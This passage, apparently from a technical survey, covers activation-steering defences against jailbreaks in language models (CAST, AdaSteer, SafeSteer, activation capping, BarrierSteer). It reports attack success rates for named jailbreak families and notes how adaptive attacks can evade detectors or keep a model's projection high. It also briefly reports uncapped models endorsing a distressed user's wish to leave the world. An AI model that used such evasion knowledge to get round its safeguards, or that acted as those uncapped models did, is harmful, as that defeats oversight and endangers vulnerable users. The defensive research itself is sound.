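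2. Use enough requests to detect the change that matters. With 100 requests and a true success rate of 10%, chance alone can move the result by about 6 points either way.
3. Test the exact vector, layers and strength that will go into use, and repeat the test whenever any of them changes, as Xiong and colleagues recommend. If the product will steer in both directions, test both. On Llama-3.1-8B, positive and negative steering each weakened safety.
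4. Compute the overlap with the refusal direction, which is quick. A clearly negative value is a reason to test harder, but a value near zero doesn't clear the vector, since most of the damage remained after Li and colleagues removed the overlap.
5. Repeat the attacks with random vectors of the same length at the same layer. *From Stories to Features* (2026) used three of these as a control. On Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness score under random steering ranged from 0.38 to 0.53 depending on the strength. If random vectors do as much damage as the real one, the size of the push is probably to blame, and correcting the direction won't help much.
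6. Measure refusals of harmless requests, both ordinary ones and ones that sound dangerous. *From Stories to Features* sorts the replies to 100 harmless prompts into safety refusals, claims of inability, requests for clarification and real answers, which gives more information than a single refusal rate.
7. After tuning on jailbreaks, test on whole categories that the tuning left out, and measure the vector's intended effect again.

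## Steering toward refusal with a strength that depends on the input

Steering a model toward refusal with a fixed strength is a poor defence against jailbreaks, because the strength needed to make it refuse some disguised requests also makes it refuse harmless ones. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured where prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answers fall along the model's refusal direction. Zero is the average for plain harmful requests that the model answers, and lower numbers are further from refusal. Three sets of harmless prompts averaged −41 to −51, while six of seven jailbreak families averaged −64 to −75. If refusal depended only on this position, any fixed strength that made the model refuse those jailbreaks would make it refuse the harmless prompts too.

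*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a search for a fixed push that restores refusal when an attack supplies the start of the model's reply. The researchers varied the layer and strength of a harmfulness vector on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The best settings brought refusal of harmful requests back to 71–83%, but the model then also refused 40–50% of harmless ones. A monitor that read the same representation without changing it caught every attacked harmful prompt with no false alarms. The activations evidently contained information that distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, which the fixed push did not use.

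### Deciding from the prompt is feedforward control

The methods below use the prompt to determine in advance whether to steer the model toward refusal, or how strongly. Control engineers call this feedforward control. For example, a feedforward heating system turns up the furnace when an outdoor thermometer shows that the weather is getting cold. A feedback system would use an indoor thermometer, which also registers the furnace's effect.

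In the earlier one-number example, the setpoint was 4 and a hostile input shifted the projection by d = −3. A feedforward controller that estimates the shift as e applies a push of 4 − e, and the projection ends at

y = 4 + d − e

With a correct estimate, the projection ends at exactly 4, better than the 3.3 that feedback reached. But if the attack is disguised so well that the estimate is 0, the projection ends at 1, no better than with the fixed push. Feedforward also can't detect when its push is too weak. If each unit of push has half its usual effect, the controller still applies 7 units and the projection ends at 0.5, while feedback would end at about 2.7.

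Feedforward does have practical advantages. It can act before the model writes its first token, and it can't cause the growing oscillations that an overly strong feedback loop can.

### A gate that opens for harmful prompts

The simplest design is a gate. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors, a refusal vector v and a condition vector c that represents harmful prompts. Their method, known as CAST, applies

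h ← h + gαv

where g is 1 if the similarity between h and its projection onto c is on the chosen side of a threshold, and 0 otherwise. CAST checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the gate opens, the push then applies to every token of the answer.

To make c, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random harmless instruction. The refusal vector came from 100 ordinary instructions combined with typical openings for refusing and complying replies. A search over the training prompts chose the gate's layer, threshold and side. They then tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. These are the average refusal rates:

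| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 44% | 2% |
| Fixed push | 93% | 85% |
| CAST | 84% | 4% |

The gate keeps most of the benefit and removes nearly all of the needless refusals. But the harmful prompts were plain requests in the same 45 categories as the training data, with no jailbreaks, so the test shows only that the gate detects undisguised harmful requests.

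Zhao and colleagues later ran CAST against seven jailbreak families. It raised the average share of attacks refused from 45% to 63% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 41% to 42% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 30% to 34% on Gemma-2-9B. They attribute these results to CAST's gate, which separates plain harmful prompts from harmless ones but misses jailbreaks that resemble harmless prompts. CAST competes with their own method, and they may not have found its best settings, but their explanation fits how the gate was made.

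### AdaSteer's two readings

AdaSteer replaces the gate with a variable strength. It takes two readings from the prompt: x₁, its position along the refusal direction, and x₂, its position along a second direction that runs from harmful requests to harmless ones. The edit is

h ← h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂, with α₁ = w₁x₁ + b₁ and α₂ = w₂x₂ + b₂

The first term pushes the model towards refusal, and pushes harder when the prompt is further from refusal. The second pushes towards compliance when the prompt looks harmless. In Zhao and colleagues' formula, v₂ is the part of the second direction that lies along the refusal direction, so both terms push along the same line and AdaSteer in effect uses two measurements to set a single steering strength.

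The second reading protects harmless requests. Without the compliance term, Llama's average defence stayed at 92%, but it answered only 74% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 98%. On Qwen, the second reading hardly separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts, and Zhao and colleagues credit further tuning for AdaSteer's good results there.

Both strengths are limited because too large a push garbles the text, whereas activation capping limits the activation itself. On Llama, the published settings are α₁ = −0.02x₁ − 1.2, with a minimum of 0.08 and a maximum of 0.22, so the strength varies only for prompts with x₁ between −71 and −64. Three of the attack families have an average x₁ below −71, where the strength stays at its maximum.

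Fitting AdaSteer takes very little data. For each model, Zhao and colleagues used 5 to 15 harmful requests that it answered, the same number that it refused, and the same number of harmless requests. They then adjusted the settings using borderline harmless prompts and four popular role-play jailbreaks.

This table shows the percentage of attacks refused with no steering, with Jailbreak Antidote and with AdaSteer, in that order. Jailbreak Antidote steers with a fixed strength and changes only selected components of the activation.

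| Attack family | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (role-play template) | 57 / 92 / 100 | 92 / 88 / 100 | 6 / 6 / 91 |
| AutoDAN (automated search for readable prompts) | 30 / 100 / 100 | 47 / 86 / 98 | 31 / 47 / 95 |
| Cipher (encoded requests) | 0 / 61 / 82 | 0 / 72 / 88 | 0 / 0 / 75 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 60 / 94 / 90 | 88 / 100 / 92 | 90 / 98 / 86 |
| Jailbroken (hand-made, including encodings) | 61 / 79 / 85 | 46 / 60 / 78 | 57 / 61 / 86 |
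| Multilingual (less common languages) | 67 / 44 / 100 | 14 / 78 / 90 | 1 / 1 / 86 |
| ReNeLLM (rewritten and nested in another task) | 37 / 66 / 86 | 3 / 3 / 96 | 27 / 78 / 82 |
| **Average** | 45 / 77 / 92 | 41 / 70 / 92 | 30 / 42 / 86 |
| Harmless requests answered | 94 / 91 / 98 | 95 / 93 / 91 | 86 / 83 / 93 |
| Answer quality (50 = unchanged) | 50 / 46 / 50 | 50 / 43 / 48 | 50 / 47 / 48 |

(Two published averages, for unsteered Llama's defence and for harmless requests answered by Qwen with Jailbreak Antidote, don't match the individual results, so the table recalculates them.)

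AdaSteer's average advantage is large, but against GCG it did worse than the fixed push on all three models, and on Gemma it did slightly worse than no steering. A quarter of the encoded requests got past it on Gemma. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, it stopped only 56% of Cipher attacks and 48% of ReNeLLM attacks.

The scores also measure how often models refused, not how harmful their answers were. The judge checked only whether an answer explicitly refused, so if a model failed to decode a request and gave a useless reply, that would count as a successful attack. This could partly explain the zeros for unsteered models in the Cipher row.

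Zhao and colleagues used none of the seven attack families in the fitting. But AIM comes from the same list of popular templates as the four used for tuning, so the high scores against it are the least surprising. None of the attacks was adapted to AdaSteer.

### Harmless requests that resemble attacks

An independent comparison found less favourable results on false refusals. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 50 harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless requests that kept either the original's structure or its alarming words.

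They tested a fixed push, CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer. The last of these, by Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, computes its push by multiplying the activation by a learned matrix D:

h ← h + λDh

Sheng and colleagues first restrict D so that Dh is approximately zero for a sample of harmless activations. Within that restriction, they fit D so that Dh is close to the refusal vector for harmful activations. The method could still change the activations of a harmless prompt unlike those in the sample.

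These are the averages over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Harmful requests and variants refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30% | 98% | – |
| Fixed push | 90% | 52% | −16 |
| CAST | 73% | 80% | −1 |
| AdaSteer | 85% | 83% | −6 |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 90% | −7 |

All three input-dependent methods refuse clearly fewer harmless requests than the fixed push, but they also stop fewer harmful ones. Results vary widely between models, however. With AdaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B refused 35% of the harmless neighbours, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' tests it failed to answer only about 2% of dangerous-sounding harmless requests. The neighbours are probably harder because each one imitates a specific request the steering is supposed to stop.

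General ability tests can miss this problem. With CAST, Llama's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, while its refusal rate on harmless neighbours rose by 26 points. The harmful variants use new wordings, but nobody chose them to defeat the steering.

### SafeSteer for models that read images

Models that accept images can also receive harmful requests through a picture. Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, train a classifier on the model's activations to estimate the probability p that an input is malicious, and use it to set the strength:

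α = α₀(2p − 1)
h ← h + α|h|v

Here |h| is the length of the activation, so the push scales with it. The direction v also depends on the input. SafeSteer runs the model on the input with and without a safety reminder, subtracts the activations, and strengthens the part of the difference that lies along a few directions found from other harmful and harmless inputs. It steers only the beginning of the answer (steering the first 30 tokens gave the best balance on one model).

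SafeSteer's steering strength can be negative. At p = 0.9 it pushes the model towards safety at 80% of the maximum strength, and at p = 0.5 it doesn't push at all. At p = 0.1 it pushes the model away from safety at 80% of the maximum, which is meant to make answers to harmless questions more informative. If an attack makes the classifier rate a harmful request as harmless, SafeSteer therefore does more damage than CAST would, because it pushes the model away from safety instead of leaving it unsteered.

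Zeng and colleagues tested 40 harmful requests in eight forms, one plain and seven with attacks such as altered images or text drawn into a picture. Steering lowered the average attack success rate from 63% to 6% on LLaVA-v1.5 and from 24% to 4% on Qwen2.5-VL. Scores on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary image questions, changed from 28.1 to 29.8 on LLaVA-v1.5 and from 52.6 to 52.5 on Qwen2.5-VL.

Much of this improvement comes from something other than steering. SafeSteer also adds a safety prefix when the classifier detects a threat. On LLaVA, Zeng and colleagues added the components one at a time:

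| Components | Successful attacks out of 320 | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 201 | 28.1 |
| Safety prefix on every input | 68 | 9.2 |
| Prefix only when the classifier detects a threat | 68 | 27.8 |
| With the unrefined steering vector | 43 | 28.0 |
| With the refined steering vector | 35 | 29.7 |
| With strength that varies with p | 19 | 29.8 |

The prefix and classifier account for 133 of the 182 attacks stopped. Varying the strength stopped 16 more attacks than the same system did at a fixed strength. This gain is useful, but its size is uncertain because the attacks were based on 40 underlying requests.

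The classifier separated attacks from MM-Vet questions almost perfectly, but that is easier than recognising harmless questions that sound dangerous. MM-Vet scores are also a poor guide to how often the model needlessly refuses such questions. The classifier's training data included jailbreaks from a large public collection, so some attack types in the test may also have appeared in training. The figures above cover only the fixed set of attacks, and Zeng and colleagues tested adaptive attacks separately.

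*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a restriction like AlphaSteer's to vision-language models. On MiniGPT-4, attack success fell markedly as steering strength increased, while MM-Vet scores stayed stable.

### Training on simulated jailbreaks

A method fitted to known jailbreaks may fail on new ones. *Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses no jailbreak prompts in training. Instead, it takes activations from harmful requests that the model refuses and shifts them to simulate those of a successful jailbreak. A small network then learns to move the simulated activations back towards refusal and to leave activations from harmless requests unchanged.

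A third-party summary of *Steering Beyond the Support* on the site Paper Notes describes the details. The network assigns each activation a score, f(h), that is high where the model refuses. Steering takes several small steps uphill:

h ← h + η∇f(h)

The gradient ∇f(h) points in the direction that raises the score fastest, and η sets the size of each step. Both the direction and the strength of the steering therefore depend on h. Training makes the gradient small around harmless activations and large around simulated jailbreaks. It alternates between finding the simulated jailbreaks that the current steering handles worst and improving the steering on them.

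In control terms, the network is feedforward with respect to the model's response. Each step uses the activation as edited by the previous step, but the network gets no new information from the model's later layers or its answer, so it could compute all the steps from the initial activation.

The summary lists about 2,000 training prompts: 500 ordinary instructions, 500 borderline requests and 1,000 harmful ones. The test used six jailbreak families, all absent from training:

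| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 14.9% | 59.7% | 33.3% |
| Attack success, AlphaSteer | 5.4% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Attack success, new method | 4.0% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| Utility, no defence | 56.5 | 56.4 | 74.8 |
| Utility, AlphaSteer | 37.9 | 31.4 | 49.8 |
| Utility, new method | 46.5 | 36.6 | 53.5 |

Utility here is the average score on three ability tests minus the percentage of borderline harmless requests refused. The new method refused 16–23% of those requests, and its utility was 10 to 21 points below that of the undefended models. AlphaSteer did worse, but the new method's results are still hard to reconcile with the abstract's description of harmless behaviour as unchanged. The comparison also doesn't include a fixed push, so it can't show how much the input-dependent field improves on one.

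The best argument for simulated training comes from a separate experiment with AlphaSteer on Mistral. After AlphaSteer was trained on only some of the jailbreak families, attack success was 1.8% to 8.4% on those families but above 30% on the ones it hadn't seen. Performance on familiar families can therefore be a poor predictor of performance on new ones.

The new method was also tested against two attacks adapted to it. On Mistral, attack success was 63% without the defence. With it, success was 7% for standard attacks, 13% when the attacker optimised against the defended model, and 16% when the attacker also tried to weaken the steering. The adapted attacks roughly doubled the success rate, but the defence kept most of its effect. According to the summary, encoded requests may also produce activations that the simulation can't reach. The six attack families tested don't include encodings,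 on which AdaSteer had some of its weakest results.

### What fixed attack sets leave untested

On Gemma, AdaSteer refused 86% of attacks on average across seven attack families. This average applies to an attacker who picks one family at random, but a real attacker can try them all. If AdaSteer's failures in the seven families were independent, an attacker who tried every family would succeed on about 66% of requests. The true figure could be much lower or higher, depending on whether the same requests succeed in several families, and the published results don't include it.

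The fixed sets also contain only single requests, so they leave out conversations that gradually become harmful. A gate applied only to the opening prompt could miss the change. Checking the whole conversation before each reply would help only if the detector had been tested on long inputs.

Most importantly, the prompts in a fixed set weren't written to evade the defence's detector, and a prompt that does evade it can weaken the push or turn it off. A fixed push has no detector to evade, and *CounterSteer* (2026) reports testing an always-on steering defence against attackers who adapt to it. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) shows that results on a fixed set can be misleading for a defence that reads activations. JBShield had reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings on Llama-3-8B, but an attack adapted to its detector succeeded 46% of the time on average.

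## Keeping activations within a permitted range

A steering method can set a permitted range for the model's activations and edit only those that leave it, instead of deciding from the prompt how strongly to steer. It checks every token, so it can respond when a conversation that started harmlessly becomes harmful. Activation capping is the simplest version and limits a single projection. Barrier functions, which come from control theory, allow ranges with more complicated boundaries.

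### The Assistant Axis

Developers train a chat model to play a helpful assistant, but it can also play a pirate, a ghost or a fraudster, and it may be more likely to cause harm in those roles. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that measures how close a model is to its usual character. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

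Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, under five different system prompts per role. Another language model judged how fully each answer played its role. The models also answered the same questions as themselves, either with no system prompt or with a neutral one. Averaging the activations over the tokens of these answers gives the axis:

v = (average h as the default Assistant) − (average h over the fully played roles)

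The vector v is a difference in means, computed separately at every layer. A high projection onto v means the model is close to its usual character.

Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most. It closely matched the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Consultants and reviewers were at the Assistant end, and ghosts and bards were at the other. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity. Qwen, for example, invented a birthplace and years of work experience.

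### Which conversations cause drift

A model can move away from its usual character during a conversation even if nobody is trying to jailbreak it. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. To measure it, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion of AI. Another AI model played the user, and they repeated the experiment with three different models in that role.

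Coding conversations stayed near the Assistant end of the axis. Writing conversations mostly did too, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for a particular creative voice. Therapy and philosophy conversations drifted much further, and Llama drifted most when discussing philosophy. The lowest projections tended to follow emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience. Practical questions and requests for edits kept the projection high.

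The projection depended mainly on the user's latest message, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. A numerical summary of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the projection had moved since the previous answer. In one example, a jailbreak cast Qwen as a broker of insider-trading tips. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the projection returned to its usual range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

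Lu and colleagues tested whether a low projection leads to harm by giving models different roles in the first turn and asking a harmful question in the second. They used 2,750 openings, each followed by 440 different questions. The first-turn projection correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value, so it explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. Models that started near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the outcome depended on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

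Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent, which can work through hundreds of steps. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long agentic coding sessions, compares a model's answers after such a session with its answers after filler text, and does find persona drift. It measures drift from answers rather than activations, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that coding never causes drift.

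### How activation capping works

Activation capping applies this edit:

h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

where v has length one and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and h stays the same. If it is below τ, the edit adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ. (Despite the name, this version sets a floor. Replacing min with max would set a ceiling.)

For example, with τ = 2, a projection of −1 is 3 too low, so the edit adds 3v, raising the projection to 2. A projection of 5 stays at 5. Adding 3v to every activation would also raise the first projection to 2, but it would raise the second, which needed no correction, to 8.

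The cap is a special case of the target method that Herbster and colleagues used for honesty, with the trigger and the target set to the same value. An activation just below τ therefore moves only slightly, which avoids a sudden jump at the boundary. Unlike controllers that track a setpoint, the cap does not change projections above τ.

Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that each later layer adds to the residual stream and can push the projection back down. They got the best results by capping layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, with the cap applied at every token.

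To choose τ, the researchers collected the projections of 912,000 answers, some from the default Assistant and the rest from models playing other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that this value is also close to the average projection of ordinary Assistant answers.

If that is right, the cap is stricter than it sounds, because a floor at the Assistant's average would also change roughly half of ordinary answers, though most of them probably only a little. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour untouched.

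The 25th percentile also seems too low for the average Assistant answer. Role-play lowers the projection, so that average should be above most of this mixed collection. Lu and colleagues may have counted percentiles from the Assistant end. Anyone reusing the method should check where τ falls among their own model's ordinary answers before copying the percentile.

### How much harm the cap prevents

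The main test used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play someone willing to help with a harmful request. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama, while Anthropic's summary gives a reduction of roughly 50%. Lu and colleagues report no capping results for Gemma.

Many attacks still succeed with the cap. Without it, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a reduction of 50% to 60% would leave success rates between 26% and 44%. When asked the same harmful questions without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

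The cap had little effect on scores in four tests, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved some scores. But none of the tests measured fiction or role-play, where a user may legitimately want the model to sound unlike an assistant. They also didn't measure how often the capped model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

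Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the percentile by comparing many settings on the same 1,100 prompts and four ability tests used for the final results. Picking the best of many settings makes a result look better than it is, though with this many prompts probably by only a few percentage points. It is less clear whether the setting would work on other kinds of attack, because every prompt in the test relied on a persona. An attack that gets harmful help while the model still acts as usual might never trigger the cap.

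The attacks also came from an existing collection, and nobody adapted them to evade the cap. An attacker who knew about the cap could look for prompts that keep the projection high, perhaps by making a harmful request look like an ordinary technical question.

Lu and colleagues also tested the cap by replaying the user messages from a few longer conversations. In one, the uncapped Qwen had encouraged a simulated user's belief that they had awakened its consciousness, and the capped Qwen was more measured. In another, the uncapped Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, whereas the capped Llama identified signs of serious distress and suggested that the user connect with other people. These examples are promising, but the replays kept the user's messages fixed, and a real user might have responded to the new answers by pressing harder.

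### From one cap to a learned safe set

A cap divides activation space with one flat boundary. Activations on one side are acceptable, and the cap moves those on the other side to the nearest point on the boundary. This is the smallest edit that makes them acceptable, because the shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, along v.

A single flat boundary may not separate harmful behaviour from safe behaviour. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces the safety polytope (SaP), a region enclosed by several flat boundaries learned from labelled examples. An activation counts as safe only if it is on the right side of every boundary, as *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) explains. If an activation is outside the region, SaP searches for a nearby one inside it.

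A barrier function describes a region of any shape by giving each activation h a score, b(h). The score is positive inside the region, zero on the boundary and negative outside. For the cap, b(h) = v·h − τ. If the safe region is where the projection v·h lies between −2 and 2, one possible score is b(h) = 4 − (v·h)².

The ODESteer method learns this kind of score from examples. In Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESTEER*, the score is the logarithm of how much more common an activation is among desirable examples than among undesirable ones:

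b(h) = log(p₊(h)/p₋(h))

ODESteer pushes the activation along the gradient ∇b(h). Suppose each group of activations forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of the same size, centred on μ₊ or μ₋. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of each density is then −½ times the squared distance to the centre, and the gradient is

∇b(h) = −(h − μ₊) + (h − μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋

This is the ordinary difference-in-means vector, which is the same for every h. Adding a fixed vector is therefore one large step up a score whose gradient is the same everywhere.

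ODESteer learns a curved score from products of the activation's components, so the direction of the push can change with the activation. In the example with a permitted range from −2 to 2, the score's slope is −2 times the projection, so the push lowers a projection of 5 and raises one of −5. A fixed vector would push both the same way. ODESteer takes many small steps so that it can recalculate the direction as the activation moves. With steps of 0.1 times the slope, a projection of 5 moves to 4, then to 3.2 and 2.56.

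Zhao, Sun and colleagues report that ODESteer improved on earlier methods by 5.7% on a truthfulness test and 2.4% on a toxicity test. In Le and Le's tests, however, it withstood rewording no better than a fixed vector. ODESteer uses its score mainly to choose a direction, whereas control engineers use barrier functions to enforce a limit.

### The rule that keeps a system inside

For a system that changes over time, a control barrier function limits how fast the score may fall:

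db/dt ≥ −αb

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. With α = 0.5, a score of 4 may fall by at most 2 per unit of time, a score of 1 may fall by at most 0.5, and a score at the boundary may not fall at all. A system that obeys the rule slows down as it approaches the boundary and never crosses it. Outside the boundary, the score must rise, and at −4 it must rise by at least 2 per unit of time. If the system's planned motion already obeys the rule, the controller leaves it alone. Otherwise, the controller makes the smallest change needed to obey the rule.

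This works well for a robot arm when engineers know how the arm moves and where the wall is. For a language model, they know neither the safe region nor an equation for how activations change from token to token. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, a method that learns the safe region from examples and uses a simple approximation of how activations change.

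Tran and colleagues took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and presented them using nine types of attack. A classifier labelled each whole answer as safe or unsafe, and every token received its answer's label. This gave about 2.75 million labelled activations for each model, all from layer 20. They then trained four small neural networks to score the activations. All four scores should be positive for a safe activation, and at least one should be negative for an unsafe one.

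BarrierSteer combines the scores into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(h)) + … + e^(−κb₄(h)))

The result is always slightly below the lowest score, so if B is positive, all the individual scores must be positive too. With κ = 1, for instance, scores of 1 and 3 combine to 0.87.

The method makes no edit while every score is at or above zero. Otherwise, it treats the difference between the current token's activation and the previous one's as the planned motion. It finds the motion u closest to that difference for which

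∇B(hₜ)·u + αB(hₜ) ≥ 0

and replaces the current activation with hₜ₋₁ + u. Since there is a formula for u, this is fast. It adds about 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 191 for SaP's search.

Suppose B is v·h − 2 and α is 0.1. If two successive tokens both have projections of −1, B is −3, so the projection must rise by at least 0.3, which takes it to −0.7. A cap would move it straight to 2. If the previous token's projection was 3 and the current one's is −1, the method adds the 0.3 to 3, so the edit moves the projection from −1 to 3.3. A small α can therefore still produce a large edit, because the method also undoes any movement towards the unsafe side since the previous token.

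### The guarantee and its assumptions

Tran and colleagues prove that the edit always satisfies the rule for the combined score. If the activation is inside the learned region, the score stays positive. If it is outside, each edit multiplies the shortfall by at most e^(−α), which is a reduction of at least about 10% when α = 0.1. In the example with two projections of −1, the shortfall drops from 3 to about 2.7. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one edit may therefore not bring the activation inside the region.

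The proof assumes that the scores are smooth, which is true of the networks in the paper. It also assumes that a straight line approximates the motion between two successive activations well. This is harder to accept, because successive tokens can be very different words with very different activations. The method measures the slope at the current activation but starts its step from the previous one. If the two are far apart and the boundary is curved, the edited activation could score lower than the proof predicts.

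The proof also covers only the activations that BarrierSteer edits, which are all at one layer. Later layers process those activations further, so the model could still write something harmful from an activation that scores as safe.

### How well BarrierSteer works

Tran and colleagues tested four models on 80 new harmful requests, using the same nine types of attack as in training. They also used an adaptive attack that searches for prompts that work against the defended model. In this table, each cell gives the percentage with no defence, with SaP and with BarrierSteer, in that order:

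| Model | Familiar attack types succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused | Maths answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 / 8.0 / 0.0 | 70 / 67 / 53 | 28 / 33 / 32 | 74 / 74 / 74 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 / 23.9 / 0.8 | 74 / 70 / 20 | 20 / 16 / 21 | 64 / 65 / 63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 / 6.9 / 1.3 | 72 / 76 / 2 | 42 / 39 / 43 | 21 / 21 / 21 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 / 5.4 / 0.7 | 62 / 63 / 25 | 28 / 29 / 29 | 25 / 13 / 13 |

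BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the familiar types of attack and increased refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous by at most 4 percentage points. An adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time on Gemma, though its success rate had a standard deviation of 23 points between training runs.

The adaptive results depended heavily on α. Tran and colleagues report using 0.01 for this comparison, but their detailed results show that the figures for every model except Qwen2-1.5B come from α = 0.1. With 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, 61% on Ministral and 19% on Llama. The Gemma result is slightly worse than having no defence.

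The choice of edit also matters, even with a good detector. In a further test on Gemma, Tran and colleagues used the learned score only to decide when to steer, then applied an untuned edit, either a fixed vector or directional ablation. The familiar attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time with the fixed vector and 12.5% with directional ablation, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer.

The curved boundary probably helps too, though a flat one achieves most of the reduction in harmful answers. In another experiment on Qwen2-1.5B, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and combined them. The rate of harmful answers fell from 22.8% to 2.9% with flat boundaries and to 0.9% with curved ones. They ran this experiment at α = 1 and didn't report how often the model refused harmless requests. With the HarmBench barriers, steering at α = 1 made the same model refuse 77%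 of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and lowered its general-knowledge score from 56% to 38%. The drop to 0.9% may therefore have come with a large loss of usefulness.

### When the learned boundary is wrong

Suppose an unfamiliar jailbreak gets the model to write a harmful answer while B stays at +1. BarrierSteer makes no edit because it classifies every activation as safe. The guarantee still holds, since the activations never leave the learned region, but that region includes activations that lead to harmful text. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee depends on the learned barrier matching what is actually safe, and that BarrierSteer offers no worst-case guarantee about the text.

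The results on Gemma look like this kind of failure. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 increased the adaptive attack's success rate from 53% to 67%, when it should have lowered it if the push were simply too weak. The familiar attacks never succeeded at either strength. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 13%, but increased refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 60%.

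The edit itself could also exploit errors in the score. Finding the smallest change that flips a classifier's verdict is also a standard way to fool it, so an edit could raise B without making the answer any safer. The results on familiar attacks suggest that this is uncommon near the training data, but they provide little evidence about activations further away.

A wrong boundary can also make the method edit harmless text. The safe examples in the HarmBench training data came from answers to attacks and didn't include ordinary conversations, so a maths problem is unfamiliar input for the barrier. This might explain why Qwen2-1.5B's maths score fell by almost half, even when α was only 0.001. But several other steering methods caused a similar drop, so the cause could also be how Tran and colleagues ran the test.

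Recording B during successful attacks would help identify the cause. If B stays positive while the model writes harmful text, the boundary is wrong, and the designer needs better training examples. If B is negative and the text is still harmful after the edit, the detector worked but the edit failed, so a stronger edit or edits at more layers might help.

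## Correcting the steering from layer to layer

BarrierSteer edits activations at a single layer, so it can't respond if later layers undo the edit. A controller that works at every layer can respond by treating the layers as time steps. It adds a correction at one layer based on the activation there, then uses the activation at the next layer to set the next correction. Most of the models in these studies have a few dozen layers, so the controller can make a few dozen corrections before the model picks its next token.

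PID Steering (Nguyen et al., October 2025) and A-LQR (2026) both apply textbook control methods across layers. The A-LQR paper argues that PID Steering isn't really feedback control. Whether that is right matters for how each method would cope with an unfamiliar prompt.

### The error that a proportional controller leaves

Let e(k) be the gap between the target and the reading at layer k. Suppose a proportional controller closes a fraction K of the gap at each layer, while the model's own computation reopens it by a constant amount w:

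e(k+1) = (1 − K)e(k) + w

When the error settles, e(k+1) equals e(k), so Ke = w and e = w/K.

This is the steady-state error from the thermostat example. An integral term removes it. The controller keeps a running sum s(k) of all past errors and adds K_i times that sum to its push:

e(k+1) = (1 − K)e(k) − K_i s(k) + w
s(k+1) = s(k) + e(k)

The sum stops changing only when the error is zero. At that point, the sum equals w/K_i, so the integral push exactly cancels w. If w changes from layer to layer, the sum always lags behind and some error remains.

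For example, take K = 0.5, w = 1 and K_i = 0.1, with a starting error of 4:

| Layers passed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, proportional only | 4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Error, with integral term | 4 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.26 | 0.01 |

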